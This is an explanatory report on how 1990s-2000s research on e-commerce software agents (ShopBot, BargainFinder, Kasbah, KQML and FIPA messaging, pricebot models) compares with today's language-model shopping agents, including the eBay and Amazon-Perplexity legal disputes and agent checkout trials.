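# What 1990s and 2000s research on software agents in e-commerce got right and wrong about today's AI agents

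## What were the software agents of the 1990s, and how do today's differ?

A software agent is a computer program that acts for someone with some independence. Between about 1994 and 2010, researchers in artificial intelligence built many of them to compare prices, haggle and make deals for people on the web. They also designed message formats so that agents from different makers could communicate, rules for what counts as a promise between programs, and formulas for judging which strangers an agent should deal with. Since 2023, developers have been building a different kind of agent, based on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These agents also search, shop and negotiate, so they raise many of the same questions again, often for people who are new to them.

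"Software agent" could describe both kinds, but this report uses it only for the older, hand-written kind. In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses the actions and uses tools to carry them out.

### What researchers meant by "agent"

Pattie Maes, who led an agents group at the MIT Media Lab, expected people to delegate tasks to software instead of directing each one with a mouse. As MIT News explained in 1995, people gave their computers roughly one click or menu choice per task, which becomes unwieldy as computers take on more tasks. Maes's 1994 article *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (excerpted by Elon University) compared an agent to a personal assistant that learns its job from its user and from agents helping other users.

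Guttman, Moukas and Maes (1998), in *Agent-mediated electronic commerce*, defined software agents as programs "to which one can delegate (aspects of) a task". They wrote that agents differed from ordinary software in being personalized, continuously running and semi-autonomous. In another paper, *Agent-mediated Electronic Commerce*, Moukas, Guttman and Maes called agents autonomous instead of semi-autonomous, and added "proactive" and "adaptive". In practice, their agents were closer to semi-autonomous. A user gave the agent a price range and a deadline, the agent worked out how to get the best deal within them, and the user kept final control.

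The definition that stuck in the wider field came from Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, who asked four things of an agent:

- autonomy: it operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state
- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly people, through some agent communication language
- reactivity: it perceives its surroundings and responds in time to changes in them
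- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals

Wooldridge and Jennings called this the weak notion of agency, and even a background process on a server can meet it. Some AI researchers wanted a stronger notion, and described or built their agents in terms of beliefs, intentions and obligations. Researchers never settled on one definition. Wooldridge and Jennings repeated a remark by the computer scientist Carl Hewitt that the question "what is an agent?" is as embarrassing for agent researchers as "what is intelligence?" is for everyone else in AI.

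Two other attributes on their list, veracity and benevolence, matter more for commerce than the definition does. Veracity is the assumption that an agent will not knowingly pass on false information. Benevolence is the assumption that agents have no conflicting goals, so each tries to do what others ask of it. Both assumptions are reasonable for a team of programs with one owner. In a market, veracity is at best doubtful, and benevolence is false because the buyer wants a low price and the seller a high one.

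Guttman and colleagues explained why researchers turned to e-commerce. They argued that delegating a task makes sense when automation saves much time or money, when the user can easily state a preference, when a poor decision does little harm, and when missing an opportunity does a lot. Buying a known CD at the lowest price meets most of these conditions. They noted that a preference is hard to express when choosing a gift, and that a mistake is expensive when buying a car. The web had also made many catalogues accessible to programs, though their owners had laid them out for people to read. Commercial hopes were high too, and Wooldridge and Jennings cited a forecast by the consultancy Ovum that the agent industry would be worth some $3.5 billion by 2000.

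### The six stages of buying

To show where agents could help, Guttman and colleagues adapted a model from marketing research that divides a purchase into six stages.

1. Need identification: the buyer becomes aware of a want. Software did little here beyond simple alerts, such as Amazon's "Eyes" program.
2. Product brokering: the buyer works out what to buy. PersonaLogic filtered products by the features a shopper insisted on. Firefly found people with similar tastes and recommended what they had rated highly.
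3. Merchant brokering: the buyer works out whom to buy from. BargainFinder and Jango, the early price-comparison agents, belong here.
4. Negotiation: the parties settle the price and other terms. In Kasbah, a marketplace at MIT, agents haggled for their owners, and AuctionBot at the University of Michigan ran auctions that users' own bidding programs could enter.
5. Purchase and delivery: money and goods change hands.
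6. Service and evaluation: the buyer gets support and decides whether the whole thing was worth it. Kasbah let the two sides rate each other.

Guttman and colleagues thought agents were best suited to stages two to four, where the work consists of filtering information, weighing it against personal taste and watching for changes over time. In their chart of seven representative systems, the row for purchase and delivery is blank. People still entered the payment details themselves, so an agent could waste its owner's time but not much of the owner's money.

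### Dealing with strangers' agents

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. In a multi-agent system, several agents interact, often for different principals. The system is open if anyone's agent may join or leave and no one fully controls the whole. A company's scheduling agents in its own warehouse form a closed system, so an engineer can rewrite any agent that misbehaves. In an open system such as a public marketplace, a buyer's agent deals with sellers' agents whose code it cannot inspect and whose principals may gain from cheating. Much of the research programme grew out of this difference between open and closed systems, and it had four main strands.

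Researchers worked on communication first, because programs from different makers need a common message format. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (Botti, 2025) traces this work to a US defence research project of about 1990, which concluded that agents need a notation for facts, an ontology (a formal vocabulary with agreed meanings), and a language for messages. The best-known message languages, KQML and the later standard from the industry body FIPA, labelled each message with the act it performs, such as informing or requesting. The idea came from the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who held that speaking is often a way of doing something.

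Researchers had to define what changes when an agent makes a promise, such as when a seller's agent sends "I will deliver by Friday". One influential answer was the social commitment, a publicly recorded obligation of one party to another, with rules for creating, fulfilling, cancelling and releasing it. The record has to be public because outsiders cannot check what another program intends.

Research on negotiation split into work on protocols, which set who may offer what and when, and strategies, which determine what an agent offers within those rules. Online auctions had already removed the need for bidders to gather in one room. Guttman and colleagues pointed out that people still had to manage their own bids for days, and hoped to hand this tedious task to agents.

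The fourth strand dealt with whom to believe. Trust, in this literature, is one agent's own estimate of how another will behave, for instance how likely a seller is to ship the goods. Reputation is what others report about a party's past conduct, often combined into a score. So reputation is evidence, and an agent can weigh it together with first-hand experience to arrive at trust. The two can come apart. A buyer may trust a seller nobody else has heard of after ten good purchases, or distrust a highly rated one on the suspicion that the seller's friends wrote the ratings. Kasbah had a simple version of both: the ratings were reputation, and each user could set a score below which the agent would refuse to deal. A trust model is a formula or procedure for making the estimate. (Moukas and colleagues also used "trust" for a user's confidence in the user's own agent, which is a separate problem.)

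A few dates help to place all this:

- 1994: the July issue of Communications of the ACM (1994) carries a group of articles on intelligent agents, including the one by Maes.
- 1996: FIPA begins issuing standards for agent communication.
- 2002: three existing meetings merge into AAMAS, still the field's main conference.
- 2007: Hendler (2007), in *Where Are All the Intelligent Agents?*, complains of much talk and few real-world implementations. McBurney and Luck (2007), in *The Agents Are All Busy Doing Stuff!*, reply that agent technologies are everywhere.
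- Late 2000s: a European research programme on "agreement technologies" brings negotiation, norms, trust and reputation under one heading.
- 2023: developers release a burst of frameworks for language-model agents.
- 2024–2025: Anthropic publishes MCP, a protocol that connects an agent to tools and data, and Google follows with A2A, which connects agents to one another.

### How a language-model agent works

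*The AI Agent Index* (2025) describes current agents as compound systems that combine a general-purpose model with "scaffolding", the ordinary code that supplies planning, memory and tools. The user writes a goal in plain text, and the scaffolding puts it into the model's prompt with a description of the available tools, such as a web browser or a payment service. The model writes a next step, such as a search query, and the scaffolding runs the search and adds the results to the prompt. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the scaffolding stops the loop.

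| | Software agent (1990s–2000s) | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source of goals | Settings in a form: a price range, a deadline | Free text, which the model interprets and breaks into steps |
| Knowledge | Explicit facts and rules that a programmer can read and edit | Implicit in the model, plus whatever the prompt, memory and tools supply |
| Language | Formal messages with a fixed vocabulary | Mostly ordinary language, with structured formats for calling tools |
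| Predictability | Usually the same action for the same input; fails outside its rules | May act differently on identical inputs; copes with many cases nobody foresaw |
| Cost of copying | Copies are cheap, a new kind of agent is expensive | Copies are cheap and so are variants, but each one running uses paid computing |

Users can ask for more in free text than they could through Kasbah's form. The request "Sell my bike before I leave in June, and I'd rather it went to a student" includes a preference for a student buyer, which the form had no field for. But it omits the lowest acceptable price, which the form required and a language-model agent may have to guess.

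*Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compares how older knowledge-based programs and language models handle a new fact. The older program stores the fact, adjusts related entries and uses it from then on. If someone gives a language model the name of a company's new chief executive, the model itself doesn't change. It can use the name only while it remains in the prompt, so developers attach external memory to make the fact last. However, an agent built on a language model starts with a great deal of knowledge that nobody had to type in.

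Predictability is harder to score than the table suggests. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa et al., 2025) points out that many language models vary their output even with the randomness setting at zero, so a designer cannot guarantee that a safety procedure will run. But a market of predictable agents can also behave unpredictably. At a round table on agentic AI, Robohub's *AIhub coffee corner* (2025), the computer scientist Sanmay Das recalled two simple pricing programs on Amazon, each of which set its price as a fixed multiple of the other's. With the multiples Das gave, 110% and 99%, every full round of repricing raised both prices by about 9%. Both programs followed their owners' instructions exactly, and a used biology textbook ended up listed in the millions of dollars.

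The row on copying doesn't show the larger economic change. Copying any program costs almost nothing, but designing and debugging an agent that behaved differently from the last one used to cost money. Developers can now generate whole batches of agent profiles, as Bădică and colleagues describe. One principal can therefore deploy a thousand agents that look like a thousand different customers, which is a problem for any scheme that treats ratings as the opinions of separate people.

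### Is the new field reinventing the old one?

Botti thinks that when companies describe "agentic AI" as software that pursues goals, takes initiative and coordinates with other software, they are largely describing what Wooldridge and Jennings called an agent and what the field has long called a multi-agent system. He worries that people who do not know the earlier work will repeat its mistakes and solve its problems again. At the Robohub round table, Sarit Kraus gave the example of a recent paper that had reinvented contract nets, a scheme from 1980 in which one agent announces a task and others bid for it. La Malfa and colleagues, who include Wooldridge, looked for research on language-model agents that act at their own pace, as agents in any real market must, instead of taking turns. They found 22 such works, while one list of the literature includes more than 1,400 articles.

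These critics mostly come from the older field and have a stake in its being remembered, but they also acknowledge its limits. Botti calls the ability to break an arbitrary instruction into steps a leap beyond agents that had only a fixed library of plans. In *Agents have come a long way…*, the agent researcher Vizzari accuses the new developers of having "no past", but he admits that the old research had less impact than other parts of AI and that Hendler may have had a point in 2007.

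Others think the old theory does not explain the new systems. Abou Ali and Dornaika (2025), in *Agentic AI*, use the term "conceptual retrofitting" for describing language-model agents in the old vocabulary. Their main example is the belief–desire–intention design, in which a program keeps explicit records of its beliefs, its goals and the actions it has committed to. A language-model agent built on today's common frameworks generates its next step statistically from a prompt, and need not contain any such records. They argue that describing it as if it did hides how it works and creates a "false sense of continuity" between incompatible designs. They still recommend hybrids of the old and new methods.

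*Helicase* (2026), a paper on mapping supply chains, presents a blunter, commercial version of this view. It lists four reasons why earlier multi-agent research stalled in industry: bespoke agents cost too much to design and debug, they did not scale past toy problems, their coordination was fragile, and they could not generalise beyond their hand-written knowledge. According to the paper, language-model agents address all four. If so, much of the old literature gives advice about problems that developers no longer have. Many developers assume this without arguing for it. For example, Meiklejohn's (2026) overview of the research for practitioners, *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 1*, dates the "first wave" from March 2023.

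The claim seems right about design effort and general knowledge, but weaker about coordination. Meiklejohn's own survey includes a March 2025 study of seven multi-agent frameworks. Each failed on 41% to 87% of its tasks, and the most common faults included repeated steps and missed stopping points. Models have improved greatly since then, but Meiklejohn classes those faults as system design problems, which a better model does not automatically fix.

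In a keynote at AAMAS in May, *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, Wooldridge (2026) asked what lessons the new era can take from three decades of research. The answer probably depends on which research. The retrofitting objection is strong against theories of what goes on inside an agent, but much weaker against rules about what passes between agents. For example, a rule that a seller forfeits a deposit for failing to deliver does not refer to the seller's internal design, and an outsider can check delivery in the same way whether hand-written rules or a language model run the account. The rule still assumes that the seller changes its behaviour when it stands to lose money, which would need to be tested for any given language-model agent.

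## What became of the first shopping agents, and do today's face the same obstacles?

Comparing prices was one of the first jobs that software agents did for the general public. In 1995 Andersen Consulting put BargainFinder on the web. A user typed in the name of a music CD, and BargainFinder sent a search request to nine online shops, picked the price out of each reply and listed the results. Its programmers had to write separate code for every shop, and that code could stop working whenever the shop changed its pages.

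### How ShopBot worked

ShopBot, a research program from the University of Washington, removed most of this work. Doorenbos, Etzioni and Weld (1997), in *A Scalable Comparison-Shopping Agent for the World-Wide Web*, describe how it prepared for an unfamiliar shop, starting from the address of the home page:

1. It followed links from the home page to find forms that a visitor could fill in. It discarded any that asked for a name, address and phone number, since those were clearly not search boxes.
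2. It decided what to type into each box from the words next to it, using a hand-written list of synonyms for each product attribute.
3. It searched for a nonsense product name to find out what the shop's "not found" page looked like.
4. It searched for several popular products and removed the top and bottom parts that all the result pages shared. It cut the rest into lines and reduced each line to its layout, such as "list item, text, link, text". Then it scored each layout by how often it came with text, a price and the expected product details, and took the winner to be the shop's format for a product.

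This took 5 to 15 minutes, and ShopBot had to do it only once unless the shop redesigned its site. When a user asked for a product, ShopBot searched every shop at the same time and sorted the offers by price. It didn't really understand the language on the pages, but it worked because shops lay out their catalogues consistently for human customers. Somebody still had to describe each new kind of product by hand, which took the researchers a day for CDs.

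To test ShopBot, Doorenbos and colleagues asked seven people who were new to online shopping to find the best prices for four pieces of software. The table gives each group's average, with times in minutes and seconds.

| Group | Time | Netscape Navigator | eXceed | Microsoft Word | Quicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShopBot (3 people) | 13:20 | $30.71 | $373.06 | $282.71 | $42.95 |
| Netscape's search tools and the addresses of 12 shops (2 people) | 112:30 | $38.21 | not found | $282.71 | $41.50 |
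| Netscape's search tools only (2 people) | 58:30 | $40.95 | $610.00 | $294.97 | $42.95 |

Doorenbos and colleagues had expected the list of shops to help, but the people who had it took the longest. The researchers suspected that these people made mistakes because checking shop after shop was so tedious. The study had only seven participants, and the researchers were testing their own program. Still, the ShopBot group finished 45 minutes sooner than the faster of the other two groups, and it paid more than another group only for Quicken, which one person with the list found for less at a shop ShopBot didn't cover.

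The researchers also asked someone unfamiliar with ShopBot to find software shops with a search page. ShopBot could shop at all ten that person found, though it needed help at one where the search form was behind a clickable picture. It mostly had trouble understanding meaning. For example, it could not tell an upgrade from the full product, so upgrades appeared at the top of the list because they were cheaper.

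### Shops that did not want to be compared

A third of the CD shops that BargainFinder queried blocked all its requests. Guttman and colleagues explained that merchants do not want to compete on price alone, and that BargainFinder bypassed the other services on their sites. But just as many little-known shops wrote to Andersen Consulting asking to be included. Only shops that competed on price or wanted more exposure liked the agent.

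Doorenbos and colleagues tested BargainFinder informally and reported a similar pattern. It tried eight shops and succeeded at three. Three others blocked it, and at the remaining two it failed to find products that were there, perhaps because its code was buggy or out of date.

ShopBot's commercial successor, Jango, got around the blocking. Netbot, a company co-founded by Etzioni and Weld, released a test version in June 1997. The University of Washington's *Software robot uses UW technology to ease on-line shopping* (1997) announced that Jango could "even initiate an order". BargainFinder had sent its requests from one central site, which a shop could recognise and refuse. The original Jango sent them from each user's own browser, so they looked like requests from ordinary customers. Guttman and colleagues called this "aggressive interoperability" and pointed out that it left merchants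 few ways to stop agents from reading their public catalogues.

None of these products lasted long as an independent agent. BargainFinder closed. The web portal Excite bought Jango's maker, Netbot, in late 1997 for about $35 million and used Jango in its shopping channel, with a list of shops that Excite maintained. Excite's successor went bankrupt in 2001.

Comparison shopping survived, but many later sites stopped extracting prices from shops' pages and let shops send in their own price lists, usually for a fee per click or per sale. Google's comparison service was free to shops at first but began charging for listings in 2012. Shops no longer had a reason to block a service they were paying for, but the service now earned its money from the sellers rather than the shoppers it advised.

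### The forecast of falling prices

In the late 1990s, many people expected shopping agents to do far more damage to sellers than they did. If every buyer had an agent that checked every shop in seconds, a shop that charged slightly more than its rivals would lose all its customers. Sellers would respond with "pricebots", programs that reset prices automatically, and software would then handle both buying and pricing without people. Jeffrey Kephart's group at IBM imagined an economy with billions of software agents trading with one another. The simplest economic prediction was that competition would push prices down to cost.

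Amy Greenwald and Kephart tested this idea with a model in *Shopbots and Pricebots* (1999) and got a stranger result. In their model, several sellers offer the same product and have the same unit cost. Some buyers choose a shop at random and buy if the price is no more than the product is worth to them. The rest use a shopbot and buy from the cheapest shop. One kind of pricebot always picks the price that would earn the most if every rival kept its current price.

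Suppose there are two sellers and 100 buyers. The product costs $5 to supply and is worth $10 to each buyer. Forty buyers choose a seller at random, 20 going to each, and the other 60 use the shopbot.

- If both sellers charge $10, each sells to 50 buyers and earns $250.
- One seller cuts its price to $9.99. It gets all 60 shopbot users as well as its own 20 random buyers, and earns $399.20. The other is left with 20 buyers and earns $100.
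- The other seller undercuts in turn, and the price falls a cent at a time.
- At $6.25, the cheaper seller earns 80 × $1.25 = $100. The other could earn the same amount by charging $10 to its 20 random buyers, so cutting to $6.24 no longer pays. It goes back up to $10.
- The seller at $6.25 can now charge $9.99 and still be the cheapest, so it does, and the price war begins again.

With *S* sellers, *n* random buyers and *m* shopbot users, a product that costs *c* and is worth *v* to each buyer reaches a lowest price of

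*c* + (*v* − *c*) × (*n*/*S*) / (*n*/*S* + *m*).

If 90 of the 100 buyers used the shopbot, the price in the example would fall to about $5.26 before jumping back up. Price wars therefore push prices lower when more buyers use shopbots, but prices don't settle at cost as long as some people buy without comparing. Greenwald and Kephart also tried a cruder pricebot, which kept moving its price in the same direction as long as its profit rose. Prices stayed even higher in a market made up of these pricebots, without any collusion.

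### What happened to online prices

The first good data supported about half of the forecast. For *Frictionless Commerce?* (2000), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Michael Smith collected about 8,500 prices of books and CDs from online and conventional shops in 1997 and 1998. Online prices were 9% to 16% lower, depending on how they counted taxes, shipping and the cost of the trip to the shop. But the gap between the highest and lowest online price for the same title averaged 33% for books and 25% for CDs, which is hard to explain if buyers simply go to the cheapest seller. Brynjolfsson and Smith attributed this to branding, awareness and trust.

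These shops' customers mostly did not use shopbots, so the forecast had arguably not yet had a fair test. Brynjolfsson and Smith then studied people who did use one, a comparison site for books. About half of those who clicked on an offer did not choose the cheapest, even though the site listed the offers by price. They would pay extra for a well-known shop or one they had used before. Brynjolfsson and Smith suggested that people used the brand to judge whether a parcel would arrive on time, which they could not check in advance.

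Sellers also learned to make comparison harder. Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison (2009), in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, studied shops selling computer memory through the comparison site Pricewatch. A shop that raised its price for the cheapest type of memory module by 1% lost roughly a fifth or more of its sales. Shops responded by listing a poor-quality module near or below cost, then offering customers who clicked through better modules, on which the shops made their profit. The Ellisons also described a shop that listed a module for $1 and revealed a $40 shipping fee at checkout.

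The forecast underestimated sellers' control over what an agent could see. Hiding a shipping fee from a language-model agent is much harder than hiding it from ShopBot was, because the newer agent can go to the checkout page and read the total. But sellers can adapt again, for instance by exploiting biases in language models' choices.

### eBay v. Bidder's Edge

A shop that has no technical way to block an agent can go to court. The best-known early case is *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000). Bidder's Edge ran a site where people could search more than a hundred auction sites at once, and about 69% of the items in its database came from eBay. In 1999 the two companies tried to agree on a licence. eBay wanted Bidder's Edge to search its site only when a user asked for something, but Bidder's Edge wanted to crawl the site regularly to keep its own copy of the listings up to date. The talks failed,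 and Bidder's Edge kept crawling. eBay blocked 169 internet addresses used by Bidder's Edge, which evaded the block by sending requests through other computers.

eBay relied on an old legal claim called trespass to chattels, which covers interference with someone else's movable property. Here, the property was eBay's servers. Bidder's Edge made about 100,000 requests a day, around 1.5% of all the requests that eBay received. The federal judge accepted that this was a small load. But it used up capacity that belonged to eBay, and if the court allowed it, other companies would do the same until eBay's system suffered. In May 2000 the judge ordered Bidder's Edge to stop using automated programs to copy eBay's auction database without permission. Bidder's Edge closed its site in early 2001 and settled.

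The theory has weakened since then. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a case about unwanted emails, the California Supreme Court held that such a claim requires harm to the computer system itself. That harm is hard to show when an agent visits a few pages for one shopper.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon made a different claim, computer fraud, when it sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over its web browser, Comet. Comet's assistant can log into a user's Amazon account, look at products and buy them. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that the alleged fraud was failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Amazon had reportedly asked Perplexity about a year earlier to stop using its agents on the site. Perplexity agreed, then started again when it released Comet.

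The main law in the case is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US federal anti-hacking statute, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorization. On March 9, 2026, the district court temporarily barred Perplexity from customers' Amazon accounts. It reasoned that Amazon had not authorized the access and that customers' permission did not change this.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, cancelled that order on August 4. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how the assistant works. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the computer to carry out. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so the judges held that the user was the one who accessed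 Amazon, with the help of a tool. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak because it amounted to a worry that the assistant might not choose the best product or price.

Netbot made the same design decision in 1997. Its agent, Jango, sent requests from the user's browser so that shops could not tell them apart from a customer's. Bidder's Edge, by contrast, had used its own computers and copied the listings in bulk. In 2026, similar routing through the user's computer decided an appeal, but the ruling may not protect every new agent. Cooley points out that the judges said an agent with more autonomy, or one whose maker's servers communicate directly with the shop, could still break the law. Many agents run in the cloud rather than on the user's computer, so this exception could be large.

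The court also left open whether an agent's maker might be liable for breaching a shop's terms of service, and Amazon is now pursuing that argument. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported on September 11 that the appeals court had left its ruling in place. Ten days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The case is back in the district court, which has not yet decided the contract question.

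Amazon had also just begun blocking Muse, an assistant that Meta launched in September 2026. According to Constantin, Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, appears to store customers' login details, and bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's pages. Meta said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods.

Amazon has a commercial interest in keeping out other companies' shopping agents, as well as a legitimate concern about security when a program logs into someone's account. Perplexity's response to the suit accused the company of suppressing a rival product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). SiliconANGLE similarly argued that targeted advertising stops working when no person looks at the page, and that Amazon could lose tens of billions of dollars.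 The e-commerce writer Scot Wingo told Modern Retail (2025) that Amazon "doesn't want to just be the back end of the internet". Amazon also has its own agents, including "Buy for Me", which completes purchases from other retailers inside Amazon's app, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*.

Perplexity has argued that food-delivery apps and online travel agencies already do what Comet does. Amazon replies that those services operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. The companies disagree about whether the shop or its customer gets to decide if an agent may be used, and the hacking statute was poorly suited to settling that question.

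### Agent checkout in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI tried to persuade shops to accept outside agents, while Amazon tried to keep them away. Fortune (2025) reported that in September 2025 OpenAI and the payments company Stripe launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy things without leaving ChatGPT. It started with Etsy sellers in the US, and the companies promised to add more than a million merchants on Shopify, which provides software for online shops. The merchant handled delivery and returns, and OpenAI took a fee on each completed sale.

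OpenAI's Instant Checkout lasted about six months. In early March 2026 Shopify's president told investors that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, as reported in Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Shoppers seem to have been unenthusiastic too. The trade newsletter Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) reported that under 1% went on to buy, against an industry average of 3–4%, though it is a weak source for such a number. Later in March, OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Times of AI that the first version "did not offer the level of flexibility" it had wanted.

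ChatGPT still helps people find products, but retailers handle the checkout and now build their own apps inside ChatGPT. *OpenAI shifts ChatGPT shopping plans to retailer-run apps* (Mishra, 2026) reports that shoppers who want to buy go to the retailer's own website. Walmart's app has account linking, a loyalty programme and Walmart's own payment system, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Revamps Shopping Features, Drops In-App Checkout* (2026).

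The 2026 holiday season was the first big test for the agents that remained. More than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to help them choose, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150, according to *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026). *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. Stripe had processed $40 billion in payments over the same days of 2025, so agents accounted for roughly 0.05% of the money.

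The same season looks very different in growth figures. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counted 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 peak season. Forter sells fraud prevention to online shops, and its data covers only its own customers, who may not be typical. A multiple like that also means little when the starting point was close to zero. The agent orders were large, averaging $218 against $98 for direct purchases, which might help explain why agents' share of Stripe's money was higher than Manic's share of orders. Only 20% of the agent orders went through a commerce protocol, a standard interface that a shop provides for agents. Presumably most of the others went through pages designed for people, as BargainFinder's requests did.

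Sellers are again expected to pay. Landymore reports that Muse is free for users and that Meta hopes transaction fees will cover the cost of running agents, which is higher than for chatbots. Steve Mott, a payments consultant, wrote in Digital Transactions' *Is the Party Already Breaking Up?* (2026) that some AI companies expected card-processing fees to double to about 5% to cover their share. Mott also complained that merchants had little say in the new systems. Google's payment protocol for agents, in which shoppers sign mandates for what an agent may buy, had 60 organizations behind it, none of them an individual merchant.

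This arrangement could recreate the problem with paid comparison sites. LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* describes a distinction MIT researchers drew between "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors, and "bring-your-own" agents, which users control and take from site to site. A platform's agent is convenient and has better access to data, but it may never show a competitor's product. Muse and Comet visit other companies' shops, so they look more like bring-your-own agents. But if merchants' fees fund them, their makers have a reason to favour the shops that pay.

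### Was ability ever the obstacle?

In the 1990s, the agents' limited abilities were the bigger obstacle for most kinds of shopping. ShopBot could find the cheapest copy of Microsoft Word, but it could not have judged whether a sofa was comfortable or whether a seller looked dishonest. But for standard products at shops that let it in, it already did the job better than its test users did by hand. For those products, the bigger problem was shops refusing to let it in, which a better agent couldn't have solved.

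Language-model agents can handle far more products and messier pages than the first shopping agents could, but the dispute over access has hardly changed. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) describes retailers as split over how much access to give agents. Andersen Consulting found the same split among the nine CD shops its agent searched. A little-known shop gains customers when an agent lists it beside the market leader, whereas Amazon already has the customers and makes money from what they see while they browse.

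Merchants' interests are only part of the explanation. Few people bought anything through Instant Checkout, even though Etsy, Shopify and Walmart had all signed up for it. Many shoppers seem happy to take an agent's advice but not to let it pay. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions. Researchers in the 1990s did not face this problem because their agents generally stopped before payment.

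It is hard to know how much of this reluctance will last. Stripe's head of economic research, quoted by Landymore, called agent checkout "a three-month-old technology" and said that people who try it seem to come back. Shoppers might also use agents more if Amazon didn't block them, so some of what looks like distrust may result from lack of access. Amazon's "Buy for Me" could help separate the two explanations, because Amazon supports it and has a very large number of customers. If few of them use it, access is probably not the main problem.

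Even if shoppers come to accept shopping agents, established retailers have good reasons to keep control of the checkout, where they can promote a loyalty scheme, sell an accessory and maintain a direct relationship with the customer. They would probably give it up only to agents that bring in customers they could not otherwise reach, and a small shop is much more likely than Amazon to gain customers that way.

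## Do agents need a formal language to talk to each other?

The shopping agents of the 1990s read pages that shops had written for people. Researchers expected sellers to have agents too, so that a buyer's agent could ask a seller's agent for a price. They spent about a decade designing a formal language for these exchanges. Today's agents can write to each other in English, so they may not need a formal language.

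### Speech acts and KQML

The designers started from speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin set out in lectures in 1955. Someone who says "I promise to pay you on Friday" makes a promise by saying those words. Austin distinguished the words themselves, the act a speaker performs in saying them (such as warning or promising), and the effect on the listener. The same words can perform different acts. "The shop closes at five" might be a plain fact, a warning or a hint to hurry up. John Searle later worked out conditions for each kind of act. A sincere promise, for example, is about the speaker's own future action, and the speaker intends to carry it out. People usually infer from context which act a speaker means. Programs of the 1990s could not, so the designers had the sender label every message with the act it performed.

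This label is called the performative. KQML, the first widely known agent communication language, had performatives such as `ask-if` (is it true that…?), `tell` and `reply` (listed in Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne's 2013 lecture slides). The content of a message went in a separate notation such as KIF, a version of first-order logic in which people could also write ontologies. KQML's designers let groups of developers add performatives. *CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) cites surveys which found that these additions produced incompatible dialects that were hard to use without the original developers. KQML also had no performative for making a promise, which is a strange gap in a language that agents might use for trade.

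### One message, field by field

The industry body FIPA had 56 member organisations by 2002. In its library of message types, FIPA (2002) defined 22 performatives and gave an example of each. For a call for proposals, the example is a buyer's agent that wants an offer on 50 boxes of plums:

| Field | Value | What it tells the seller's agent |
|---|---|---|
| `performative` | `cfp` | This is a call for proposals, so the sender wants an offer |
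| `sender` | agent *j* | Who is asking |
| `receiver` | agent *i* | Who should answer; the sender could also list several agents |
| `content` | *i* sells 50 plum, at any price *x* below 10 | The action, and the blank to fill in |
| `language` | `fipa-sl` | Which logical notation the content uses |
| `ontology` | `fruit-market` | Which vocabulary gives "plum", "sell" and "price" their meaning |

FIPA (2002) added seven optional fields in a companion standard on message structure. A sender can use them to set a deadline for the reply, number the conversation so that an agent can tell it apart from others, or name the interaction protocol, which is the pattern of messages that the two sides will follow. The performative is the only compulsory field.

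The formal content leaves out much that a buyer would care about. It includes the number 50, but the word "boxes" appears only in FIPA's English explanation. It also doesn't name a currency or specify whether the limit of 10 applies to each box or to all of them. The `fruit-market` ontology would have to define all this, and both agents' programmers would have to know that ontology in advance.

### What "inform" means

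FIPA defined its performatives in a logic of beliefs and intentions. Each definition has a precondition, which must hold before an agent sends the message, and a "rational effect", which is what the message is meant to bring about. For a sender *s* that informs a receiver *r* of a statement φ, these are:

- precondition: Bₛφ ∧ ¬Bₛ(Bifᵣφ ∨ Uifᵣφ)
- rational effect: Bᵣφ

Bₛφ means that *s* believes φ. Bifᵣφ means that *r* either believes φ or believes that φ is false. Uifᵣφ means that *r* is unsure but leans one way. In words, the sender must believe the statement and must not think that the receiver already has a view on it. The message is meant to make the receiver believe it too.

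Suppose a seller's agent informs a buyer's agent that plums are in stock. The buyer's agent may conclude that the seller's agent believes this and wants the buyer's agent to believe it. FIPA let the buyer's agent decide whether to believe the statement, based on how much it trusted the seller's agent to be sincere and reliable, but gave no method for working out how much trust is reasonable.

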